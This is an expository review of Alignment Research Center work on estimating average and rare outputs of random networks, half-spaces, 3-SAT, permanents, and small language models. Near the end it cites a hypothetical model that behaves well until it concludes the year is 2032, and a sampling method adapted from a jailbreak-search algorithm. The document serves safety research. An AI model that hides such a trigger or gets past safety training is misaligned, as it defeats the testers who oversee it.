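Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They varied K from 1 to 4 and used five random draws of the weights. They estimated the true averages from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples. They measured computation in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

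| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Factorised algorithm compared with sampling at equal cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller mean squared error |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | larger error once K reaches 4 |

A sampler would therefore need about 1,000 times as many operations to match the method's result for two layers. The method is exact for a single hidden layer. For four, its best versions beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude.

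A fairer comparison might be with quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sampled inputs more evenly than chance would. Wu and colleagues found that it reduced sampling's error by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than their own method did. They also got similar results with two other activation functions, GELU (a smooth alternative to ReLU) and tanh (whose output always lies between −1 and 1). For tanh they had to add a random constant to each neuron's input, because otherwise every output would average exactly zero by symmetry.

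The operation counts make the method look somewhat more efficient than its existing code is. The table of cumulants is symmetric, since κ(x₁, x₂, x₃) equals κ(x₂, x₁, x₃), and the code computes such equal entries more than once. Wu and colleagues subtracted this redundant work from their counts, which removes about five-sixths of the operations in the matrix step for the basic algorithm with K = 4. This is a reasonable way to judge the algorithm, but nobody has yet written code that needs so few operations.

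When measured by running time on a graphics processor, the algorithms still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but they generally did less well than the operation counts suggest. ARC says they often do worse than sampling by this measure, and that it made no serious attempt to optimise them. Most of the running time is spent on a small fraction of the operations, which the code carries out inefficiently, so better code could probably close much of the gap.

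The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since opened the problem to outsiders. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites contestants to estimate the average output of random networks as accurately as possible within a limit on computation. ARC worked with AIcrowd, which runs the contest, on a way of counting operations that reduces the advantage of heavily optimised code.

### Rare events

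The Gaussian approximation did worst in the tails of the two-neuron example, and tail events are what ARC most wants to estimate. Wu and colleagues tested estimates of tail probabilities on networks of width 256. They replaced the last of four activation functions with a threshold step, so that the average output is the probability that the step's input exceeds 3. They used the factorised algorithm with K = 3, drew 205 sets of weights, and sorted the results into seven ranges of probability, each spanning a factor of ten.

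The algorithm used about as much compute as N = 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30 per cent of the event's probability, even for events 100 times rarer than 1/N (about 0.00018). To match that accuracy for events this rare, sampling would need about 11 occurrences of the event, and so about six million runs.

They also compared cumulant propagation with two cleverer sampling methods. One estimates the mean and variance of the last input from samples and assumes a Gaussian. The other also estimates the third-order cumulant from samples, then corrects for it with the same Hermite formula. For probabilities below 1/N, cumulant propagation was the most accurate of the three and the Gaussian method was the least accurate, though both sampling methods were more accurate than answering zero.

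The Gaussian method did about equally well whether its means and variances came from samples or from cumulant propagation, so most of its error came from assuming a Gaussian distribution. Adding a third-order cumulant helped, and cumulant propagation estimated that cumulant more accurately than 5,695 samples could.

The advantage lasted until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1/N. Beyond that, no method did much better than always estimating zero. One reason is that corrections to a Gaussian matter more further into the tail. For an input with a skewness of 0.05, the third-order correction adds 22 per cent to the estimated probability that the input exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations. At five standard deviations, it slightly more than doubles the estimate. A series cut off after a few terms is unlikely to be accurate when its corrections are that large.

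The estimates are also differentiable, so their gradients can be used to adjust each weight to lower the estimated average. Wu and colleagues used this to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with 36 samples per step, which took a similar amount of computation per step. They suggest two possible reasons. The first is that the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the network being trained soon stops being random. The second is that sampling errors vary from step to step and tend to cancel, whereas the error in the mechanistic estimate is a bias that may persist.

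### Depth and narrow networks

For any fixed depth, the theorem for the factorised algorithm implies that it beats sampling once the network is wide enough and the tolerance small enough. It gives no indication of how quickly the required width grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the output variance, is at most

c_K·(L/n)^K,

where c_K depends only on K. If so, the width would have to grow in proportion to the depth to keep the error constant. They reached the conjecture through a heuristic analysis of how errors build up, so it is itself a heuristic estimate, and they say the exact dependence on depth is difficult to analyse.

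Their evidence for the depth part comes from networks of width 256 with up to 12 hidden layers. Among the deeper networks, the measured error grows roughly in proportion to L^K. Its square root, the typical error, therefore grows about as √L for K = 1, as it would if the errors from each layer were uncorrelated. For K = 2 it grows about as L, as it would if each layer added an equal error in the same direction, and for K = 4 it grows about as L². These rates are all much slower than the explosive growth from repeated squaring in a circuit. But 12 layers is a short range for distinguishing growth rates, and these tests kept L/n below 0.05.

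Some of the growth comes from dividing by the output variance. In a very wide ReLU network, the variance is about half of the mean squared output with 2 hidden layers, a third with 4 and a sixth with 8. The output of a deeper network depends less on its input, so the same absolute error is larger relative to the variance. The comparison with sampling is still fair, because sampling estimates the average output more accurately when the output varies less.

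The conjecture also fits the pattern in the tests. When the depth doubles, sampling's error relative to the variance doesn't change, and each run takes about twice as much computation. The factorised algorithm's error rises by a factor of 2^K and its computation by a factor of about 4. Doubling the depth should therefore reduce its advantage by a factor of 2^(K+1), which is 16 for K = 3 and 32 for K = 4. An advantage of about 1,000 at two layers should fall to roughly 30 to 60 at four layers and between 1 and 4 at eight. The four-layer prediction agrees with the measurements, and the eight-layer prediction may explain why K = 4 loses its advantage at around that depth.

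Wu and colleagues found that tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse in narrow networks, particularly when they are also deep. In some of these cases the mean squared error was more than ten times the output variance, whereas the expected squared error of a single random run equals the variance. A network with 12 hidden layers of 16 neurons has L/n = 0.75. Higher powers of this ratio shrink slowly, and a larger constant c_K could easily cancel the reduction.

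Sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. Wu and colleagues believe that some mechanistic algorithm could also achieve this, but they haven't found one. ARC lists networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width as an open case, in which the conjectured bound doesn't shrink as the network gets larger. It is also unknown whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the width stays fixed and the required error keeps falling. A sampler can always reach a smaller error by running longer, but cumulant propagation can only raise K, which may increase its error on a narrow network.

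## Random half-spaces and low-degree polynomials

Wu and colleagues use polynomials to approximate activation functions, each of which takes a single number. Polynomials can also approximate a whole computation with many inputs. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats, so 3x₁²x₂ has degree 3. The best approximation is still the one with the smallest mean squared error.

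The first problem ARC tackled after adopting the matching sampling principle was geometric. Each vector v defines a half-space, the set of points x with v·x ≥ 0, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Given k random vectors in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the probability that a random point lies in all k half-spaces. A ReLU neuron with weights v is active when v·x is positive, so this is also the probability that all k neurons in a single ReLU layer are active at once.

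Computer scientists outside ARC have studied closely related problems. O'Donnell and colleagues (2022), for example, study a version in which the points are strings of bits. They look for one small, fixed set of points that gives roughly the right answer for every collection of m half-spaces, including the worst case. Using such a set removes the randomness, but ARC would still count it as a form of sampling.

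### Two half-spaces

With two half-spaces we can compare the approximation with an exact answer. Let v₁ and v₂ have length 1, let x be a standard Gaussian point, and write u₁ = v₁·x and u₂ = v₂·x. These are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ = v₁·v₂, and the probability that neither is negative is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

For ρ = 0.5, which means the vectors are 60 degrees apart, this is exactly 1/3.

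To estimate the same probability with polynomials, let h₁ be the function that is 1 when u₁ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and define h₂ in the same way. The probability is the average of h₁h₂. The Hermite expansion of h₁ begins

h₁ = 0.5 + 0.399·u₁ − 0.066·(u₁³ − 3u₁) + …

with no term of degree two. The estimator cuts this off at some degree, multiplies by h₂ and averages. Cutting it off at degree zero leaves the constant 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is the same as presuming independence, so the presumption of independence is the crudest of the polynomial approximations. The degree-one term adds 0.399 times the average of u₁h₂, which is 0.1995, and raises the estimate to 0.3296.

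| Degree of the approximation | Estimated probability | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 0.2500 | −25% |
| 1 | 0.3296 | −1.1% |
| 3 | 0.3329 | −0.1% |
| Exact answer | 0.3333 | |

The polynomials themselves are poor copies of h₁. At u₁ = 3, where h₁ is 1, the straight line gives 1.70, and at u₁ = −3 it gives −0.70. Its typical error is 0.30, and adding the cubic term only lowers this to 0.25. The estimates are much better than this because an error in h₁ matters only to the extent that it overlaps with h₂. The full series for the probability is

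1/4 + (1/2π)·(ρ + ρ³/6 + 3ρ⁵/40 + …),

so the degree-three parts of the two functions contribute in proportion to ρ³, which is only 1/8 here. If the two half-spaces were identical, with ρ = 1, nothing would shrink the higher terms. The estimates would be 0.25, 0.409 and 0.436, and the truth would be 0.5.

In older uses of the assumption, the polynomial has to resemble the function itself. ARC's polynomial only has to give the right average after it is multiplied by the remaining factors, and a much lower degree can be enough for that. *Gaussian Approximation of Convex Sets* (2023) describes an older example, the "low-degree" algorithm that computer scientists have long used to learn monotone functions of n bits (those whose output never falls when an input rises). The paper gives its running time as roughly 2^√n, because the learned polynomial needs a degree of around √n.

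### Multiplying in one half-space at a time

ARC's algorithm for k half-spaces is a deduction–projection estimator of the kind Wu described. It starts with the constant function 1. At each step, it multiplies its current polynomial by the next function hₜ, then replaces the product with its best polynomial approximation of degree d or less. After the last half-space, it returns the exact average of the final polynomial.

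Suppose there is a third half-space, also at 60 degrees to the other two, and d = 1. The algorithm approximates h₁ by 0.5 + 0.399u₁. After multiplying by h₂, the best straight-line approximation is

0.3296 + 0.1995·(u₁ + u₂).

Multiplying by h₃ and averaging gives 0.3296/2 + 0.1995 × (0.1995 + 0.1995) = 0.244. The true probability is 0.25, and independence gives 0.125.

This example extends to any number k of half-spaces. Let z₀, z₁, …, zₖ be independent standard Gaussians, and let uᵢ = (zᵢ − z₀)/√2 for i = 1, …, k. Every pair of u's has correlation 0.5. The u's are all non-negative exactly when z₀ is the smallest of the k + 1 draws, so the true probability is 1/(k + 1).

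| Half-spaces | Exact | Independence | Degree one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.330 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.244 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.031 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.043 |

For ten half-spaces, the degree-one estimate is less than half the true value but still more than forty times the independence estimate. The error grows because the projections all err in the same direction, each discarding some of the positive dependence between the half-spaces.

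These vectors all lean towards a common direction, whereas random vectors in n dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical correlation of 1/√n, or 0.1 for n = 100. The approximation is therefore much more accurate for random vectors. For two random half-spaces in 100 dimensions, assuming independence is as accurate as sampling with about 730 points, and the degree-one estimate is as accurate as sampling with about 18 million.

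ARC sets d to the largest whole number for which n^d is at most 1/ε², the number of samples used by the sampling method it is compared with. With n = 100, d is 2 for 10,000 samples and 3 for a million. For fewer than 100 samples, d is 0, so the algorithm presumes independence and its estimate is (1/2)ᵏ. The correlations are small enough that dropping everything above degree d typically gives a squared error of order 1/n^(d+1), which is smaller than ε² because n^(d+1) is bigger than 1/ε². A polynomial of degree d also has at most about n^d coefficients, so the algorithm stores at most about one number per sample.

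Speed was harder to achieve than accuracy. Sampling takes about n/ε² operations for each half-space. The obvious way to find the best polynomial is linear regression, which multiplies a 1/ε² × 1/ε² matrix by a vector of length 1/ε² and so takes about 1/ε⁴ operations. To match a million samples in 100 dimensions, regression takes about 10¹² operations, while sampling takes 10⁸. ARC found a faster method by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials. It takes about (log 1/ε)²/ε² operations per half-space, which is no more than sampling takes unless 1/ε is above 2^√n. For n = 100, that threshold corresponds to about a million samples, ignoring constant factors.

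### Choosing what to keep

Low degree turns out to be the right criterion for half-spaces, but other problems may need a different one. The Alignment Research Center later described a general way to choose, which it calls mechanistic L² sketching. (L² refers to measuring the size of a function by the average of its square.)

Suppose an estimator has multiplied together the first few factors of a long product. Let g be this partial product and f the product of the remaining factors. The goal is to estimate the average of f(x)g(x) over random x. The estimator must replace g with a simpler function, the sketch, without changing this average much. Working out f would take too much computation, but the distribution of the remaining factors is known, so the estimator can use it to identify which features of g are likely to affect the average for a random f.

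The kernel K(x, y) contains this information. It is the average of f(x)f(y) over random choices of f, and it measures how strongly the remaining product at x goes together with the remaining product at y. Linear algebra breaks the kernel down into eigenfunctions, which are mutually orthogonal patterns e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. Each has an eigenvalue λⱼ, which is the average squared overlap between f and that pattern. The overlaps with different patterns are uncorrelated. If g contains an amount aⱼ of pattern j, then discarding a set of patterns causes a mean squared error of

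the sum of aⱼ²·λⱼ over the discarded patterns.

This is at most the largest discarded eigenvalue times the average of g². The estimator should therefore keep the patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

The bound also explains why the method can compete with sampling. The eigenvalues are never negative, and they add up to the average of f². If the estimator keeps the m largest, the next one is at most 1/(m + 1) of that total. A given point lies in each random half-space with probability 1/2, so if i of the k factors are already in g, the average of f² is 2^−(k−i) and the average of g² is 2^−i. One projection then has a mean squared error of at most 2^−k/(m + 1), which is almost the same as the mean squared error from sampling m points, about 2^−k/m. A complete proof still has to bound the total error from all k projections and show, for each problem, that a computer can find the leading patterns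 quickly.

Half-spaces suit this method because their distribution is unchanged by rotation, so K(x, y) depends only on the angle between x and y. The leading eigenfunctions are low-degree polynomials. With n = 100 and one half-space left to multiply in, the constant function has an eigenvalue of about 0.25, each of the 100 degree-one eigenfunctions about 0.0016, and each degree-three eigenfunction about 0.00000016. A half-space has a fair amount of degree-three structure in total, but it is spread over so many directions that another random half-space hardly overlaps with it.

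### Satisfiability and permanents

The same method applies to other averages of random products, including random 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula contains many clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x₁ is true or x₄ is false or x₇ is true". The goal is to estimate how many settings of the variables satisfy every clause. A random setting satisfies any given clause with probability 7/8, so for 100 variables and 300 clauses, treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)³⁰⁰, or about 5 trillion.

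Correlations arise when clauses share variables. Two clauses with no variable in common both hold with probability 0.766. If they share one variable and setting it to true satisfies both, the probability rises to 0.781. If one is satisfied by true and the other by false, it falls to 0.750. The correct average number of solutions over all random formulas is 5 trillion, but a few formulas with enormously many solutions raise that average, so a typical formula has fewer.

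Physicists proposed a formula for the typical count in the 1990s, using non-rigorous methods that treat far-apart variables as nearly independent. *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited* (2025) proves that their formula is right when the number of clauses per variable is below a certain threshold. This is independent evidence that heuristic reasoning works on random k-SAT formulas, but it concerns a typical large k-SAT formula, whereas ARC's algorithm has to estimate the count for the particular one it is given.

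ARC also studied permanents. The permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers is the sum of n! products, one for each way to choose an entry from every row with no two in the same column. If the entry in row i and column j is 1 when worker i can do job j and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give each of the n workers a different job they can do.

When each entry is randomly +1 or −1, the products for any two different choices are uncorrelated. The average product therefore has a mean square of 1/n!, so an estimator can just output 0. For n = 20, this is more accurate than sampling until the number of samples reaches about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. ARC listed this among its solved problems in 2025, but in later notes it calls the case trivial and concentrates on entries of 0 and 1. Those products are correlated, because two choices that share an entry of 0 both have a product of 0.

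ARC reports that its methods roughly match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for half-spaces and random 3-SAT. Its methods are further behind for permanents of matrices with 0 and 1 entries. These permanents also need a different kind of symmetry from the one in the general framework that Wilson Wu of ARC developed for half-spaces and 3-SAT. Winer found an alternative algorithm for 3-SAT that uses simulated random walks. It covers functions that are sums of a small number of terms of any size, as long as the terms have random signs.

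ARC shared all of these interim results as internal notes, and says it hopes to write a paper but may not get to it for some time. The results deserve less confidence than the published theorems on wide random networks.

### Parity

Some functions, such as parity, have no low-degree part. Let x₁, …, x₁₀₀ be independent fair coin flips, each +1 or −1. Their parity is their product, which is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise.

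Every function of these coin flips is a sum of multiples of products such as x₂, x₁x₅ or x₃x₈x₉, with one product for each set of variables. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives the standard theorem that these products are orthonormal, meaning that each has an average square of 1 and any two different ones have zero overlap. Parity is the only product of degree 100, so it has zero overlap with every polynomial of degree 99 or less, and the best approximation to it by any such polynomial is the constant 0.

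This happens to give the right average for parity on its own, which is 0, but the estimate can be wrong when parity appears inside a product. Suppose one condition requires an even number of −1s and another requires an odd number. They can't both hold, so the true probability is 0. Assuming independence gives 0.25, and so does every approximation up to degree 99. Going from degree zero to degree one removed nearly all of the error for half-spaces, but here the extra degrees take more and more computation without improving the estimate. The earlier coin flips X, Y and Z = XY are a small example of the same problem.

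Parity is still a simple function because it consists of a single term. An estimator with advice that identified that term would get the exact answer, so the mistake is using degree to decide which terms to keep.

In a random problem, two factors are unlikely to depend on the same high-degree term. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible products of 100 variables, so two parity conditions on randomly chosen sets of variables almost never involve the same set. A random 3-SAT clause also contains a small parity term, the product of its three variables. There are 161,700 ways to choose three variables from 100, so another random clause has a 1 in 161,700 chance of containing the same term. More precisely, if the distribution treats all sets of three variables alike, each set accounts for 1/161,700 of the expected weight at degree three, so discarding any one of these terms does little harm.

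Symmetry between the variables doesn't rule out a large weight on full parity, because there is only one set of all 100 variables. An estimator also requires that the remaining factors put little weight on full parity. Random 3-SAT meets this condition because each clause involves only three variables and negates each of them at random.

### How far the assumption extends

Theorists rely on a similar assumption when they ask whether a fast algorithm can detect a hidden pattern in noisy data. The low-degree conjecture is that if no low-degree polynomial can distinguish data with a pattern from pure noise, no fast algorithm can either. Samuel Hopkins stated a precise version in 2018 for degrees slightly above log n. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), a survey, describes the conditions on the data as the crux of the conjecture. The problem must be symmetric, and adding a little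 noise must leave it essentially unchanged.

The conjecture includes a noise condition because of functions like parity. A list of parity conditions is a system of linear equations, which Gaussian elimination can solve quickly even when low-degree polynomials detect nothing. But *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) notes that this method fails when a very small amount of random noise is added, as do similar methods based on lattices. Theorists had therefore treated these exceptions as too fragile to count against the conjecture.

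The conjecture turned out to be false. Besides refuting Hopkins's version, the 2025 paper gives an example with random tables of numbers, where rotation does not change the distribution of the pure noise. Low-degree polynomials fail to detect the hidden pattern, but the table's largest eigenvalue reveals it. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) gives a stronger counterexample, with a hidden pattern that polynomials of degree somewhat above log n cannot detect at all. An algorithm can find this pattern in time proportional to the size of the data, even after noise replaces a small fixed fraction of the data. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives a noisy problem without the required symmetry. Judging by low-degree polynomials, the problem should take exponential time, but a polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

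*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* reports that Hsieh and colleagues proved that the conclusion does hold under a stronger kind of symmetry. If the distribution stays the same however the variables are rearranged, and polynomials of high enough degree detect almost nothing, then no method can detect more than a negligible amount after some noise is added.

None of these counterexamples contradicts ARC's results. They concern whether a pattern is detectable, and they were designed to defeat low-degree polynomials. ARC also doesn't have to assume that low degree is enough for random half-spaces, because the eigenvalues show which terms matter. But the counterexamples make it risky to assume that low-degree polynomials will work on a new problem just because it looks noisy and symmetric.

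The half-space problem becomes difficult when the distribution of the vectors is less symmetric. ARC's solution requires the vectors to be equally likely to point in any direction. ARC believes that, apart from some details, it can also handle vectors that have a non-zero average μ and may vary more or less along μ than in other directions, as long as their distribution is the same in all directions at right angles to μ. ARC has no general solution for vectors drawn from a Gaussian with an arbitrary covariance matrix, and none for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm.

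Choosing the degree d is one likely obstacle. If the vectors have 100 entries but all lie in the same four dimensions, their typical correlation is 0.5 instead of 0.1, and an estimator should choose d using n = 4. With an arbitrary covariance, the vectors may vary a lot in a few directions, moderately in some others and hardly at all in the rest, so no single value of n gives the right degree. The estimator would have to keep high-degree terms in some directions and only low-degree terms in others, and find those terms within the time that sampling takes.

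## Rare outputs of small language models

ARC's random half-spaces have a counterpart in trained language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. Each logit is a weighted sum of the model's final activations, so one token has a higher logit than another exactly when those activations lie in a certain half-space. A token has the highest logit when the activations lie in every half-space that compares it with another token. But training determines these half-spaces, and the activations aren't Gaussian, so ARC's solution for random half-spaces doesn't apply.

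*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) reports an early test of heuristic assumptions in this setting, on very small models. Gabriel Wu worked on it with Jacob Hilton while visiting ARC. Methods that search for suitable inputs did best, but later work has complicated that ranking.

### The experiment

The three models were transformers with one, two and four layers. Each was trained on web text and Python code, and had 512 final activations and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The models always output the token with the highest logit, so only the input was random.

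The inputs were random texts of 21 to 34 tokens, drawn from eight distributions. One distribution produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another English words in random order, and a third fragments of Python that end in a colon. In every distribution, the random choices at different positions are independent. The task is to estimate how often a model responds to such a text with a target token, such as "tree".

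To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) texts from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, or all of them where there were fewer. Each method could run the model about 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times per target. With that many runs, a sampler has only a 6 per cent chance of seeing an event of probability one in a million. Wu and Hilton therefore used the best single guess for all targets to represent ordinary sampling.

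They scored the estimates with a measure called Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of p to q, so the rarest targets count as much as the others. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss.

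Many methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with a·xᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and distribution. They scored each token with values fitted to the other tokens, which limits overfitting. The fit uses true probabilities that nobody would have in practice. It also hides some errors, since a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would score almost as well as a perfect one.

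### Extrapolating from activations

Two of the methods fit a distribution to the model's behaviour on ordinary samples, then extend it to events too rare to appear in them. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation.

The simpler method is Gaussian logit difference. For each sampled text, it records the target's logit minus the highest logit. The model outputs the target when this difference reaches zero. The method calculates the mean and standard deviation of the difference and treats it as Gaussian. If the mean were −10 and the standard deviation 2, for example, the difference would have to be at least five standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a similar formula with four parameters fitted to the true probabilities. The heuristic assumption is that the difference is Gaussian even in its tail, where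 Gaussian approximations are weakest.

Quadratic logit decomposition, or QLD, has five steps.

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random texts and record the 512 final activations each time.
2. Change the coordinates so that the activations have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, with no correlation between perpendicular directions. This is called whitening.
3. Find the point closest to the origin at which the target token wins, and call the direction towards it d. If the activations were Gaussian, this point would be the most likely way for the target to win.
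4. Split each recorded activation into a part a along d and a part b in the other 511 dimensions.
5. Combine every a with every b to make n² (about 4.3 billion) artificial activations, and return the fraction for which the target wins.

The last step is much faster than going through all the pairs, because for any given b, the values of a that let the target win form a single interval. A computer can therefore sort the a's once and look up how many fall inside each interval.

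For example, suppose the target wins only if a and b are both unusual, and each is independently unusual in one text out of 10,000. The true probability of a win is then one in 100 million, so 65,536 samples will almost certainly contain no wins. But they will contain about 6.6 unusual a's and 6.6 unusual b's. Pairing every a with every b gives about 43 wins among 4.3 billion pairs, which matches the true probability.

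The heuristic assumption is that a and b are independent, but whitening only ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If an unusual b were ten times as common when a is unusual as it is overall, the true probability in the example would be one in 10 million, but QLD would still estimate one in 100 million.

Both methods are only partly mechanistic, because they begin with samples. They assume that the mean and spread of the logit difference, or the separate distributions of a and b, are the same for unseen texts as for the sampled ones, an assumption that Winer's rule forbids. QLD uses the earlier layers only by running them, and analyses the weights only at the end, to find which combinations of a and b make the model output the target. Wu says activation extrapolation is based on simplified deduction–projection estimators. Seen this way, QLD has a single projection,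 which replaces the joint distribution of a and b with one in which they are independent.

### Searching for inputs with importance sampling

The competing methods search for texts that produce the target. Importance sampling draws texts from a new distribution that favours the target, then weights them to correct for the change. If a text is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original, each success with it counts as 1/1,000. The estimate is right on average, but it can be very noisy if the new distribution gives too little probability to some of the texts that produce the target.

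One method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, changes the probability of each token separately at each position. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token would raise the target's logit, and samples the tokens that raise it more often. It can miss combinations, such as a target that has the highest logit only when the last two tokens match.

The other method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, can find such combinations. It takes a random walk through whole texts. At each step it uses the gradient to propose a new token for one position, then accepts or rejects the change according to a rule that makes the walk spend more time on texts where the target's logit is high. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm for finding prompts that get around a model's safety training.

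The token-gradient method also treats tokens as independent, but this introduces no bias, because the reweighting corrects for the difference between the two distributions. A poor choice of distribution only makes the estimate noisier. QLD doesn't make this correction, so any dependence between a and b can bias its estimate.

### The ranking

The average losses over the eight distributions were as follows, with lower being better.

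| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant (ordinary sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-gradient importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, followed by activation extrapolation and then ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and tried the other four only after finalising them. The results were similar on both sets. They think the random walk overtook the token-gradient method on larger models because those models depend more on interactions between tokens.

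QLD removed 32 per cent of the constant guess's loss on the one-layer model, but only 18 per cent on the four-layer model. QLD had the lowest loss of all the methods in just one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the one-layer model with Spanish text. On the four-layer model, even the simple Gaussian method beat it for three distributions.

None of the methods was very accurate. Wu and Hilton also measured the squared error in the logarithm of the probability, with a separate fit. By this measure, estimates on the four-layer model were typically off by a factor of about 14 for the constant guess, 9 for QLD and 5 for the random walk.

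The comparison gives each method the same number of samples per target, but QLD reuses the same 65,536 samples for all 256 targets, while the importance sampling methods need new samples for each one. Importance sampling therefore had to run the model at least 256 times as often, and it also needed gradients. The extra computation doesn't matter much for someone interested in a single output, but for someone screening thousands of outputs it could outweigh the difference in accuracy.

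### What limited the recombination method

QLD can fail because a and b are dependent, or because one of them contributes too little. The gain from n² pairs is largest when both parts contribute equally to producing the target. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent standard Gaussians. If the target occurs when a + b is large enough, QLD needs roughly 1/√p samples to detect it at probability p, or 10,000 for p = 10⁻⁸. If b counts twice as much as a, QLD needs about 28,000. If only one part matters, QLD needs 100 million, the same as ordinary sampling. In the real models, b has 511 dimensions and a has one, so they chose d to maximize a's contribution.

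More samples would correct for an uneven split but not for dependence. Wu and Hilton ran QLD with far more than 65,536 samples, and it improved, then levelled off while still worse than importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption was the limiting factor. That seems right, though their result doesn't show which features of the activations cause the dependence. The fit removes errors that are the same for every target, so the harmful dependence probably varies between targets.

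### Why ARC moved to simpler networks

Wu and Hilton still considered activation extrapolation worth pursuing despite the ranking, because importance sampling has to find a text that produces the target, which is sometimes infeasible. If a model computed the SHA-256 hash of its input, for example, finding an input with a given hash would be infeasible, but treating the output bits as random would immediately give that hash's probability.

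Their other reason is that activation extrapolation might provide a new way to train models to produce bad outputs less often. A developer could try to make a bad output rarer by training the model to lower the output's estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the output and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Activation extrapolation doesn't depend on finding such inputs.

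In the October talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers would have to write documents that convinced the model they were from 2032, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies. A method that examined the model's internals might find the check for the year without such documents.

But Hilton says that sampling methods still performed better in the experiments, although ARC still had theoretical reasons to expect methods that use the internals to outperform them eventually. ARC therefore went back to models simpler than a one-layer transformer, for which it could look for the best possible algorithms and prove results. A randomly initialised network has none of the structure that a mechanistic estimator has to find and use in full in a trained network. The half-space problem and the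 work on wide random networks both came out of this change. Hilton acknowledges that nobody has shown that the matching sampling principle holds for realistic transformers.

The original test was also very different from the failures that people worry about. It used random tokens instead of natural text, and each event was a single token, which a developer could filter out. Wu and Hilton list both as limitations and note that dangerous behaviour would probably involve long outputs or actions in the outside world.

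### Repeating the test

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test with the same models, distributions and true probabilities. They found and fixed a bug in the routine that QLD uses to choose its direction d, and the corrected version did better than the published one. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in that routine after running their experiments, but didn't expect them to have affected the results.

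Parulekar and Liu also object to the fit because it uses the answers the methods are supposed to estimate. To score the raw estimates, they designed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the averages were as follows.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 456 | 453 | 380 |
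| Token-gradient importance sampling | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Parulekar and Liu's new method | 17 | 51 | 28 |

QLD now beats both importance sampling methods by a wide margin. Those methods often find no text that produces the target and return zero, which the earlier fit had replaced with a small positive number. The corrected code also helps QLD. The figures show that the original ranking depended on a correction that requires knowing the answers. The size of the gap depends on how heavily the loss penalises a zero, so it isn't evidence that QLD is several times as accurate.

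Without the fit, QLD also tends to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest targets. Combinations of a and b that produce a target therefore occur less often in real activations than they would if a and b were independent. Parulekar and Liu suspect the cause is that language model activations are heavy-tailed, with extreme values in a few dimensions, and that these heavy tails can remain after whitening.

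Their new method, GA-AMLS, also works with the final activations. It treats the whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a Gaussian. It draws 2,000 points, keeps roughly the 40 per cent closest to making the target win, and copies these until there are 2,000 again. It then moves the copies at random, without letting any drop below the cutoff for that round. It repeats this until the target wins, then multiplies the fractions kept in each round to estimate the probability. An event of probability 10⁻⁸ takes about 20 rounds, since 0.4²⁰ is about 10⁻⁸.

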